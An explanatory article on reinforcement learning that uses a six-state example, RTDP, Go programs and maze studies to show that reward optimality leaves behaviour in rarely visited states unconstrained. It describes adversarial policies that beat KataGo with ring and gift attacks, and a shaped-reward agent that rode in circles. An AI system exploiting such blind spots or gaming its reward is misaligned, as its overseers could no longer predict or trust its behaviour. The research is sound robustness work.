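# Why optimality under a reward leaves behavior in unvisited states unconstrained

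## One reward, many optimal policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers use it to train programs that play games, steer robots and, more recently, hold conversations. The designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's behavior to increase the total.

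A reward function ranks ways of behaving by what they earn in the situations that training produces. Several can earn the highest reward yet act quite differently in situations that training never produced. Knowing the reward, and that training succeeded, may therefore not be enough to predict what the trained program will do in a new situation. A problem with six states can show why, and is small enough to count every case.

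### States, actions and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of *states* (the situations that can occur), a set of *actions*, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, a distribution of starting states and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The program that picks the actions is the *agent*.

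A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The *return* is the total reward of an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first step, 0.9 on the second and 0.81 on the third. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward if the agent follows the policy. The *action value* is the expected return if the agent first takes a given action in that state and then follows the policy. The *visit probability* of a state under a policy is the chance that the agent ever reaches it during an episode.

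*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines an optimal policy as one that maximizes expected return, and notes that there may be more than one. Expected return is an average over episodes that begin in the starting states, both in that paper and in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023). Most of what follows depends on the average covering only those episodes.

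### Forty-eight policies

Consider an environment with a starting state S, four intermediate states A, B, C and D, and a goal G where the episode ends. From S, "up" leads to A, "down" leads to B and "side" leads to C. The action "go" leads to G from A, B and D, and to D from C. In each of these four states, the agent can also "wait", which leaves it where it is. Entering G gives a reward of 1, all other transitions give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

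A deterministic policy picks one of three actions in S and one of two in each of the other four states, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 policies. Because the choice depends only on the current state, a policy that waits on reaching A will wait there forever. The highest return from S is 0.9, since the quickest route enters G on the second step. The route through C and D takes one more step and gives a return of 0.81.

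| Action in S | States where the policy must go | States where it may go or wait | Number of policies | Return from S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up | A | B, C, D | 8 | 0.9 |
| down | B | A, C, D | 8 | 0.9 |
| side | C, D | A, B | 4 | 0.81 |
| any, with a wait on the route | none | none | 28 | 0 |

Sixteen policies are *optimal from the start*, meaning they have the highest possible expected return from the starting state. Only two are *optimal in every state*, with the highest possible expected return from A, B, C and D as well. These two go wherever they can, and differ only in taking "up" or "down". Twenty policies are *near-optimal*, meaning their expected return from the starting state is within ε = 0.1 of the best. These are the sixteen above and the four that go through C.

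Of the 20 policies, two are optimal in every state. One takes "up" in S, the other takes "down", and both take "go" everywhere else. Both are optimal because "up" and "down" tie in S, each with a value of 0.9, the highest available there. Which of the two a training run produces depends on the details of the algorithm. Changing "go" to "wait" in one or more states that the policy does not visit gives another 14 policies. For example, the policy that goes up, moves on from A and would wait forever in B, C and D still earns 0.9. The last four are included because of the tolerance of 0.1, and three of them would also wait in A, in B or in both.

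An unvisited state can still be reachable. Skalse and colleagues count a state as reachable if some possible trajectory from a starting state passes through it, so A, B, C and D are all reachable, even though an agent that goes up never visits B.

The set of near-optimal policies is much larger if it includes stochastic ones. Suppose the agent goes up and then, at each step in A, waits with probability p. Its return is within 0.1 of the best as long as p is at most 5/9. So a policy can wait more than half the time in a state it visits in every episode and still be near-optimal.

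### Why the objective ignores unvisited states

Writing expected return as a sum over states shows where the 14 extra policies come from. For a given policy, let the visit weight w(s) be the probability of being in state s at the first step, plus γ times the probability at the second step, plus γ² times the probability at the third, and so on. The agent that goes up and then on to G has weight 1 on S, 0.9 on A, and 0 on B, C and D. Karwowski and colleagues keep such a weight for every state-action pair and call the full list the occupancy measure. They multiply each weight by the reward for that pair and add the products to get the expected return. In the example, the only nonzero product is 0.9 × 1, for going from A to G.

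Dividing an action's weight in a state by the state's total weight gives the probability that the policy takes that action there. In an unvisited state, both weights are zero, so the ratio is undefined, and Karwowski and colleagues note that the policy there can be set arbitrarily.

In the example, the 48 policies produce only seven different lists of weights. All eight that go up and move on from A have the same list. It follows that no reward for states and actions can rank those eight against one another, however carefully someone designs it, because their expected returns are equal under every such reward. Ties are more fragile. Pay 1.01 instead of 1 for entering G from A, and "up" becomes strictly better than "down"; the number of policies optimal in every state falls from two to one, and the number optimal from the start falls from 16 to eight. The remaining factor of eight stays where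 it is. (Some changes of reward do not even alter the ranking, among them potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) for some function Φ of the state.)

A result known as the performance difference lemma puts ties, unvisited states and tolerance into a single formula. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, credit it to Kakade and Langford and state it for any two policies. If one of the two is optimal in every state, it gives the loss of the other:

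best return − return of the policy = Σ w(s) × gap(s)

The sum runs over all states, w(s) is the visit weight under the policy, and gap(s) is the return that the agent gives up by taking the policy's action once in s and acting optimally from then on. Taking "side" in S has a gap of 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, and S has weight 1, so the policy through C loses 0.09. Waiting once in A has a gap of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but a policy that goes up and always waits in A stays there forever. Its visit weights for A, which are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, add up to 9, so it loses 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, the entire optimal return. An agent that goes up loses nothing from the same gap of 0.1 in B, because it never visits B and the weight of B is therefore zero.

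When actions tie, the gap is zero, even if the state has a large weight. An unvisited state has zero weight, so a gap of any size there adds nothing to the sum. If we accept any policy whose sum stays under ε, a policy can qualify because its gaps are small or because a mistake, even a large one, occurs in a rarely visited state.

The starting states matter for the same reason. If even a few training episodes begin in B instead of S, every optimal policy must move on from B, and the number of optimal policies drops from 16 to 12. All eight that go down remain optimal, but only four of the eight that go up do. If episodes can begin in any of the five states before the goal, only the two policies that are optimal in every state remain.

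### The Bellman equation applies everywhere

A different way of defining the best behavior does constrain unvisited states. The Bellman optimality equation is a condition on the best achievable values, V*, and it must hold in each state s separately:

V*(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ × expected V*(next state) ]

The best value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted best value of the state it leads to. The equation doesn't weight states by how often they are visited. For B, it is V*(B) = max(1, 0.9 × V*(B)), so V*(B) = 1. A policy that goes up but would wait in B has a value of 0 there, so it fails the equation at B however well it does through A.

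An algorithm that solves the equation in all states and then picks a best action in each will therefore return one of the two policies from the smaller set. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus showing that a finite problem always has a single policy that achieves the best value from every starting state. Being optimal in every state therefore does not reduce the return from S, but an objective that measures only that return does not favor such a policy over others that are optimal from S.

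Skalse and colleagues write that there is in general a set of optimal policies, while the optimal values are unique. Both can be true because "unique" refers to the values that solve the Bellman equation. The 14 extra policies in the example match those values in S and in the states they visit, but have lower values in at least one other state.

Both definitions go by the name "optimal", so it is worth checking which one an author means. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, studies agents whose choices may depend on the entire history of an interaction. The standard meaning of "ε-optimal" there is a policy whose value is within ε of the best after every possible history. If we apply that definition to the states of the example with ε = 0.1, three policies qualify: the ones that go everywhere they can, with "up", "down" or "side" in S. When we measured value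 only from the start, 20 qualified.

Majeed also describes weaker standards that a learning agent has to meet only along the histories it experiences, and points out a serious flaw in them. An agent that jumps into a trap can count as optimal in the long run, because nothing better is possible once it is inside. The standards don't compare this outcome with the far better course the agent might have followed had it stayed out, because they apply only to the path it took.

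### What training does to an unvisited state

The definitions so far describe sets of policies. Training delivers one member, and the most direct way to train is to follow the *policy gradient*, that is, to change the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, represented the policy by an adjustable function of its own and updated it in this way. Write θ for the parameters, J(θ) for the expected return, π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s,a) for the action value. Then

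∇J(θ) = Σ over s of w(s) × Σ over a of π(a|s) × Q(s,a) × ∇ log π(a|s)

The last factor, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable in state s. For each state, the formula multiplies each action's direction by the action's value and by how often the policy chooses it, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by how often the policy visits the state. Agarwal and colleagues write the state weights so that they add up to one, with a factor 1/(1 − γ) in front. In practice nobody has to compute these weights. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains, the training sample consists of the states the agent visits while it acts, so they already appear with the right frequency.

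Now suppose the parameters form a table, with a separate entry for each action in each state, and the policy turns the entries for a state into probabilities by the softmax rule (each probability is proportional to e raised to the entry). The gradient for one entry is then

w(s) × π(a|s) × (Q(s,a) − V(s))

If the weight is zero, the entry gets no update. The softmax rule never makes a probability exactly zero, so the agent in the example would still visit B sometimes, and the result depends on how quickly those visits become rare. If all entries start equal, the agent takes "down" a third of the time at first, and the entry for "go" in B begins to rise. Once training has cut the probability of "down" to one in a hundred, that entry receives 3 percent of the update it would have received at the start, with all else in B equal. The final policy in B may strongly favor "go" or remain close to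 evenly split.

Convergence proofs have to deal with this. Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent on a softmax table eventually reaches the best value in every state if every state has some chance of being a starting state. They leave the question open without that condition, because they worry that the visit weight scales down the learning rate for a state's parameters. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) makes the same assumption and, where it fails, recommends computing the gradient for a different starting distribution, usually one that covers the states that some optimal policy visits. This is sensible for getting a high return, but in the example, a distribution covering only S and A would fit that description and leave B, C and D as free as before. Even when convergence to the best values is guaranteed, it can be very slow. The proof in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take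 Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) relies on a problem built so that some groups of states have much smaller visit weights than others.

Two algorithms can maximize the same return from the same start and leave different behavior in B. For example, a variant called the natural policy gradient rescales each update by a matrix that measures how strongly the parameters affect the policy on the states it visits. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for a softmax table, this rescaling cancels the visit weight, leaving an update proportional to Q(s,a) − V(s) in every reachable state. With exact values, this algorithm would keep training the agent at full strength to move on from B long after "down" had become rare. An agent that has to estimate the values from experience would still need to visit B to do so.

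*Inductive bias* is whatever makes training reach one solution rather than another that scores equally well, including the algorithm, the architecture, the input encoding and the starting parameters. In states that are never visited, this bias is easy to describe for a tabular policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient, because the entries for those states keep their starting values. It is harder to describe for neural networks.

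### Shared parameters

A neural network has no separate entry for B. The same parameters produce its output in every state, so an update that improves the policy in A will usually change it in B as well, whether or not the agent has ever been there. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use the word *churn* for changes of this kind, in inputs that were not part of the batch of data behind the update. To a first approximation, they find, the change in another state is

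change in B ≈ (gradient of the output in B · gradient of the output in A) × push in A

The push is the improvement that the update was meant to make in A, and the reward enters only through this term. The dot product measures how much the outputs in the two states depend on the same parameters in the same way. In a table, it is zero for any two different states because they share no parameters. In a network, it can be positive or negative, and it changes during training.

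These side effects are larger than most practitioners expected. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied agents that learn to play Atari video games with DQN, in which a network estimates the value of each action and the agent mostly takes the highest-rated one. After a single update, computed from 32 transitions, the highest-rated action changed in about 10 percent of states. When they asked more than 50 people who work in the field how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. Each update changed the policy much less when they replaced deep learning with a linear approximation. On toy problems, classic planning algorithms that work on tables of values changed the action roughly once per state over their entire run.

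The churn also continued late in training, after scores had stopped improving (in the game Pong they were arguably optimal). Each update still changed about 5 percent of the highest-rated actions, so the agents were moving among policies with about equal return. Schaul and colleagues checked whether the swaps were between actions that do the same thing, and most were not. The experiment is limited as evidence about unvisited states, because the states it tested came from the agent's stored past experience. The agent had been in all of them at some point, so later training could correct a bad change there, but it can't correct a change in a state that never comes up.

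The direction of the side effect depends on the network and on how it encodes its input. Two parameters are enough to show this in the six-state problem. Suppose an agent always goes up from S, and its probability of going rather than waiting is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), where the score is the dot product of the parameters with a pair of numbers that encodes the state. The parameters start at (0, 0), and A has the code (1, 0), so training in A can change only the first parameter. If that parameter rises to 4, the agent goes from A with probability 0.98 and earns just under 0.9 from the start.

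If the code for B is (1, 1), the score in B is also 4, and the agent would go with probability 0.98. If the code is (0, 1), the score is still 0, and the agent would go or wait with equal probability. If the code is (−1, 1), the score is −4, and the agent would wait with probability 0.98, having learned to wait in B entirely from being rewarded for going in A. The return and the training episodes are identical in all three cases, so predicting what the agent does in B requires knowing how its designer encoded B, a state the agent never entered.

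## States that good play never reaches: a racetrack planner and Go programs

A program that plans a drive from a starting line to a finish doesn't need the best move for positions that good driving never reaches. Optimality leaves the moves there unconstrained, so the program can skip them and save the computation, which would be as much as for any other move. The same freedom is dangerous in a game, where an opponent helps choose which states are reached.

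### A planner that skips states

The standard way to solve the Bellman optimality equation is *value iteration*. It goes through every state, recomputes its value from the current estimates for the states that can come next, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The result is optimal in every state. But as *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP* points out, people often only want to reach a goal from one fixed starting state, which makes many other states irrelevant.

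Barto, Bradtke and Singh (1995), in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic programming*, proposed an algorithm that updates only the states it meets on simulated journeys. Real-time dynamic programming, or RTDP, needs an accurate model of the problem. It is usually described in terms of costs. Each step costs something, there is no discounting, and the aim is to reach a goal at the lowest expected total cost. For each state, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the remaining cost and proceeds as follows:

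1. Begin in a starting state.
2. For each action, add its immediate cost to the expected estimate for the next state.
3. Replace the current state's estimate with the smallest of these sums.
4. Take the action with the smallest sum, choosing at random among ties, and let the model draw the next state.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the journey reaches a goal, then begin another journey.

Barto and colleagues call a state *relevant* if some optimal policy can reach it from a starting state. In the six-state problem, A and B are relevant because "up" and "down" are both optimal. C and D are not relevant. RTDP is designed to find a policy that is optimal only in the relevant states.

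Suppose every move in that problem costs 1, all estimates start at 0, and the side route is longer, so that the goal is ten moves from C. On its first journeys, RTDP tries all three actions in S and raises the estimates for A, B and C to 1. All three actions now appear to cost 2 in total. Eventually RTDP randomly chooses "side" again, and the estimate for C rises to 2. "Side" then appears to cost 3, so RTDP never takes it again. The estimate for C stays at 2, although the true cost is 10. Going and waiting in C both appear to cost 3, so the estimates don't determine which to do there.

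An error of 8 does no harm here because RTDP only has to establish that the side route costs more than 2, and an estimate that is too low can still establish that. Starting estimates that are too high, however, can make RTDP miss the best route. If the estimates for A and B had started at 5 in the original problem, "up" and "down" would have appeared to cost 6, and RTDP would have settled on the three-move route through C and D without ever finding the two-move one.

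The convergence theorem therefore requires starting estimates that never exceed the true remaining cost. Helmert and Röger, in *Real-time Dynamic Programming*, call such estimates admissible and note that RTDP can then converge without updating every state. The theorem also requires that some policy is certain to reach a goal from every starting state, and that every step before the goal has a positive cost. Under these conditions, RTDP converges to optimal behavior in the relevant states, though only in the limit of infinitely many journeys.

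### The racetrack

Barto and colleagues tested RTDP on a racetrack drawn on a grid. A state is the car's position and velocity, and each action changes the velocity by at most one unit in each direction. Actions randomly fail to have any effect some of the time. A car that leaves the track goes back to the starting line, and every move carries a penalty of 1, so the best policy finishes in the fewest moves on average.

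On the smaller of the two tracks, the car can reach 9,115 states from the starting line, but under optimal driving it reaches only about 599 of them, or 7 percent. Value iteration needed 28 sweeps and 252,784 updates to converge. Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) needed about 127,600 updates, roughly half as many, before its finishing times leveled off. It updated about 80 percent of the states no more than ten times each and never updated around 290 of them.

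Part of that saving comes from when each method stopped. Value iteration already had a nearly optimal policy after 15 sweeps, or 136,725 updates, only 7 percent more than RTDP used. But detecting this would have required test drives after every sweep, which also take computation.

RTDP visited most of the track at some point. Its early journeys wandered widely and left rough estimates that later journeys did not need to refine. The finished policy's actions in those states depend on the starting estimates, the random tie-breaking and the few updates the states received. Anyone with the model and the random seed could work out these actions by running the algorithm. If the car ended up in a neglected state, RTDP could resume its updates from there, but a frozen copy of the policy would have only the rough estimates.

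### A threat that costs nothing

Game theorists met the same problem in the 1960s. Suppose a company, the incumbent, has a market to itself and a rival is deciding whether to enter. If the rival enters, the incumbent can share the market or start a price war.

| Rival | Incumbent | Rival's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays out | makes no choice | 0 | 2 |
| enters | shares | 1 | 1 |
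| enters | fights | −1 | 0 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one equilibrium here, the rival enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the incumbent would fight any entry and the rival stays out. The rival would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent gets 2 whatever it plans to do about an entry that never happens, so neither has a reason to change. But if the rival did enter, fighting would be a mistake, since the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 1 by sharing.

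Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard in 1965. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* must be an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that could be played on its own from some point onward. The incumbent's choice after the rival enters is one such subgame, and the incumbent's best choice there is to share. The plan to fight therefore fails the test, and the rival enters. The requirement resembles being optimal in every state, except that each player's best choice depends on the others' strategies.

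Selten later suggested another way to rule out bad plans, by supposing that players occasionally make mistakes. If the rival enters by accident with probability ε, planning to fight lowers the incumbent's expected payoff by ε × 1 compared with planning to share, so sharing is strictly better for any ε above zero. This loss has the same form as the loss formula for a single agent, a visit weight times a gap.

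In this game, the rival cannot profit from the incumbent's bad plan, because it would lose 1 by entering. But in Go, an opponent can win by steering toward a position that the program plays badly.

### Go programs and their adversaries

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Programs based on neural networks have beaten the best human players since 2016. KataGo, the strongest publicly available one, learned by playing against itself. Its network assigns a probability to each move and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the results of the games.

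KataGo trains mostly on positions that arise when two copies of it play each other. If neither copy would steer toward a certain kind of position, that kind gets little or no weight in training. There was some reason to hope that this wouldn't matter, because idealized forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, and in a zero-sum game no opponent can do better than the game's fair result against an equilibrium strategy.

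In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that hope by training programs whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies during search. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions, and then to ones that searched further ahead.

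The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against this protected version and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the group. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against an unprotected KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

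Amateurs can beat this adversary, so it does not win by playing Go well. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. In the loss formula, ring positions have a large gap but almost no weight in self-play, and the adversary raises their weight.

KataGo's training produced a policy with a flaw that other programs share. Without further training, the same adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two separately trained programs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs. The flaw is therefore hardly an accident of one random seed, yet as far as Wang and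 colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in the years that players had been using KataGo.

### How the defenses fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47 percent of its games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

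Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. First, they tested later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more ring positions. Second, they trained a copy of KataGo over nine rounds, in each of which an adversary learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the adversary. Third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which gradually combines information from small neighborhoods.

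| Program | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the adversary | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
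| KataGo, May 2024 | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring, new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

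The win rates show that a deeper search helps KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move to 27 percent when it searched 65,536. The win rates do not show whether KataGo became safer from one year to the next, because the adversaries changed too.

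All three defenses failed against adversaries trained specifically to beat them, and training those adversaries often took little computation. The new adversary in the table used less than 5 percent of the computation spent on training the program it beat. But it won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 positions per move, while the original adversary won 97 percent against an undefended KataGo with the same search. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection, at least against players with limited computation.

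In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It makes this mistake even though it trained under those rules and its input marks the moves they forbid.

### Too few visits, or a limited network?

One explanation is that self-play rarely produced ring positions, so training never corrected KataGo's mistakes in them. Another is that the network cannot learn to evaluate them properly, however many it trains on. The defenses provide evidence about both explanations.

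The success against the original adversary supports the first explanation. Adding a tiny share of games that started from ring positions was enough to stop that adversary, so the network could learn to play at least those positions correctly.

But visiting some ring positions in training did not teach KataGo to defend in others. During the nine rounds, 18 percent of the games in each defense stage were against the latest adversary, and KataGo usually learned to beat it. The next adversary then won with a ring of a different size, in a different place, or with different stones inside. Human players find these variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network generalized across them much less well.

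Both explanations can be true. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions, so every program can visit only a tiny fraction of them and has to generalize to the rest. Each new variation was itself an unvisited state. Training left the mistake in place because the program hadn't visited those states, and visits to similar positions did little to remove it because of how the network generalizes.

KataGo's lead developer suspected that the convolutional network caused the weakness. It might have learned to judge whether a group is safe by passing information between neighboring points, which could fail on large groups. If so, a vision transformer should have done better. Tseng and colleagues trained one that played at the level of top humans with enough search, but the retrained adversary beat it in 78 percent of games. Even the original adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against it at 512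 positions per move, so convolution cannot be the whole cause.

Other designs may still help. *ResTNet* (2024) mixes convolutional layers with transformer layers and reports that the ring attack's average success rate fell sharply from 70 percent. Tseng and colleagues say a hybrid of this kind is more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable in some ring positions.

They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may stop exploring and settle on a way of judging groups that works on the groups both copies build. But their experiment could not separate self-play from a general weakness of neural networks, because the convolutional programs and the transformer had all learned by self-play. A cleaner test would train the same network against a varied population of opponents and then attack it the same way.

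In a discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about the attack, one commenter described two possibilities. KataGo might nearly have the right concept, with one or two faults that more training could fix, or it might have so many errors that someone can always find another. The results from 2024 look more like the second possibility, but they don't settle it. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

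### Habits that hold only along the usual route

In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) studied how an agent comes to rely on a rule that works only in the states the agent usually visits. They used mazes small enough for the rule to be visible. As a policy settles, it visits fewer states, and in those states some pieces of information always occur together. The agent can then ignore one of them without losing any reward. They call this *policy confounding*, because the agent's policy creates the misleading correlation.

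In the main example, an agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start of a maze and must go to the goal of the same color at the far end. The reward is 1 for reaching the right goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The agent can remember past observations, and at first it has to remember the color. Once it has learned to take the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can tell which goal is right from the path it is on, so it can forget the signal and still earn the full return.

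To test whether agents forget the signal, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze, which moves an agent from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that remembers the signal can still reach the correct goal, but one that goes by position alone will head for the wrong goal every time. The researchers trained the agents without ice, tested them at intervals with and without it, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

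With PPO, a policy gradient algorithm that learns from the current policy's own episodes, the agents' return on the icy maze rose at first, then fell once they had committed to their preferred paths. Their return on the ordinary maze stayed high. They had learned behavior that worked in both mazes, then lost the part their own episodes no longer required. A table with a separate entry for each state and remembered signal would not have lost it this way.

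DQN, which also learns from stored experience, did well in both versions of the maze when it kept the last 100,000 steps. When it kept only the last 10,000, its performance on the ice fell too. Once its policy had settled, nearly all the stored steps came from that policy, and the early exploration was gone. The network and the reward were the same in both cases, so the difference in behavior came from how long the algorithm kept its old data.

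More varied experience also helped. DQN worked with the small store if it kept taking random actions 10 percent of the time, and PPO stopped getting worse on the ice when random actions replaced 20 percent of its own. Both changes take the agent off its usual path often enough that the signal still matters.

In another of their mazes, random actions were not enough. The agent has to pick up a key near the start of a corridor and open a door at the end. During training, it nearly always has the key when it nears the door, even if it sometimes takes a wrong step on the way, so its position remains a good guide to whether it has the key. In the test, the agent starts beside the door without the key.

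Suau and colleagues present these mazes as illustrations and do not claim to know how common the problem is in realistic tasks. They cite earlier reports of agents that used a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to track their progress through an episode. *Breaking Habits* (2025) contrasts policy confounding with similar failures in imitation learning, where an agent copies recorded behavior and the misleading correlation is already in the recordings. In the maze with the colored signal, by contrast, position is uncorrelated with the correct goal until the agent starts choosing its path by the color.

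## Reward shaping: different rewards with the same optimal policies

The Go programs and the maze agents each had one reward that fitted many policies. Many rewards can also share exactly the same optimal policies.

Designers often rely on the fact that different rewards can have the same optimal policies. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, a learner may wander for a long time before finding any, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. This is *reward shaping*, and it can easily change the task by accident. In the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

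Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for a step from s to s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A step to a state with a higher potential usually earns a bonus, but the agent loses that bonus when it moves on, so riding in a circle no longer brings a net gain.

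### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose an agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the bonuses for the three steps add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. After n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The first term approaches zero as n grows, because γ is less than 1 and Φ is bounded on a finite set of states. If the episode ends, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero so that the first term vanishes.

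The return of every path from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Every policy's expected return also changes by the same amount, which is minus the average potential of the starting states. The differences in expected return between policies don't change, so optimal policies remain optimal and policies within ε of the best remain within ε.

The same argument works from any state. Skalse and colleagues show that shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of each state s and of every action in s. The ranking of actions within each state stays the same, even in states the agent never visits, so shaping also preserves the policies that are optimal in every state.

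In the six-state problem, let Φ(C) = 1 and let every other potential be zero. Stepping from S into C now pays 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 at once. Moving on from C to D pays −1, and entering G from D still pays 1. The route through C has a return of

0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81

which is what it was before. An agent that waits in C pays 0.1 per step for as long as it stays. If it waits forever, these payments add up to 0.9 after discounting and use up the whole bonus, so its return is zero, also as before. If the designer paid 0.9 for stepping into C and never took it back, the route through C would earn 1.71 and become the best.

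The shaping rewards can also fail to cancel if training cuts episodes short. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must be zero in the last state of such an episode too. Suppose Φ(C) = 2 and every episode stops after three steps. An agent that steps into C and waits there ends up with 0.729 × 2 = 1.458, more than the 0.9 it would get by going straight to the goal.

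Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change that doesn't have this form, other than multiplying the reward by a positive number, may make a suboptimal policy optimal under the new reward. The designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment.

Shaping does not by itself enlarge the set of optimal policies. The six-state problem has 16 policies that are optimal from the start state, with or without shaping. But shaping can affect which of them a learner reaches, and it limits what anyone can infer about an agent's goal from its behavior.

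### Which optimal policy a learner reaches

The *Q-learning* algorithm keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the value of each action a in each state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way toward r + γ × (highest estimate in s′). In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners with the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with estimates for the actions in each state s that are Φ(s) higher than the first learner's.

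On the first step, the bonus adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the shaped learner's correction. The other learner's correction contains the same two terms because its highest estimate in s′ is larger by Φ(s′) and the estimate it is correcting is larger by Φ(s). The corrections are equal, so the two sets of estimates remain Φ(s) apart, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Since Φ(s) is the same for all actions in a state, both learners choose alike if their choices depend only on differences between estimates. This is true of the softmax rule and of taking the highest-rated action, with or without occasional random actions.

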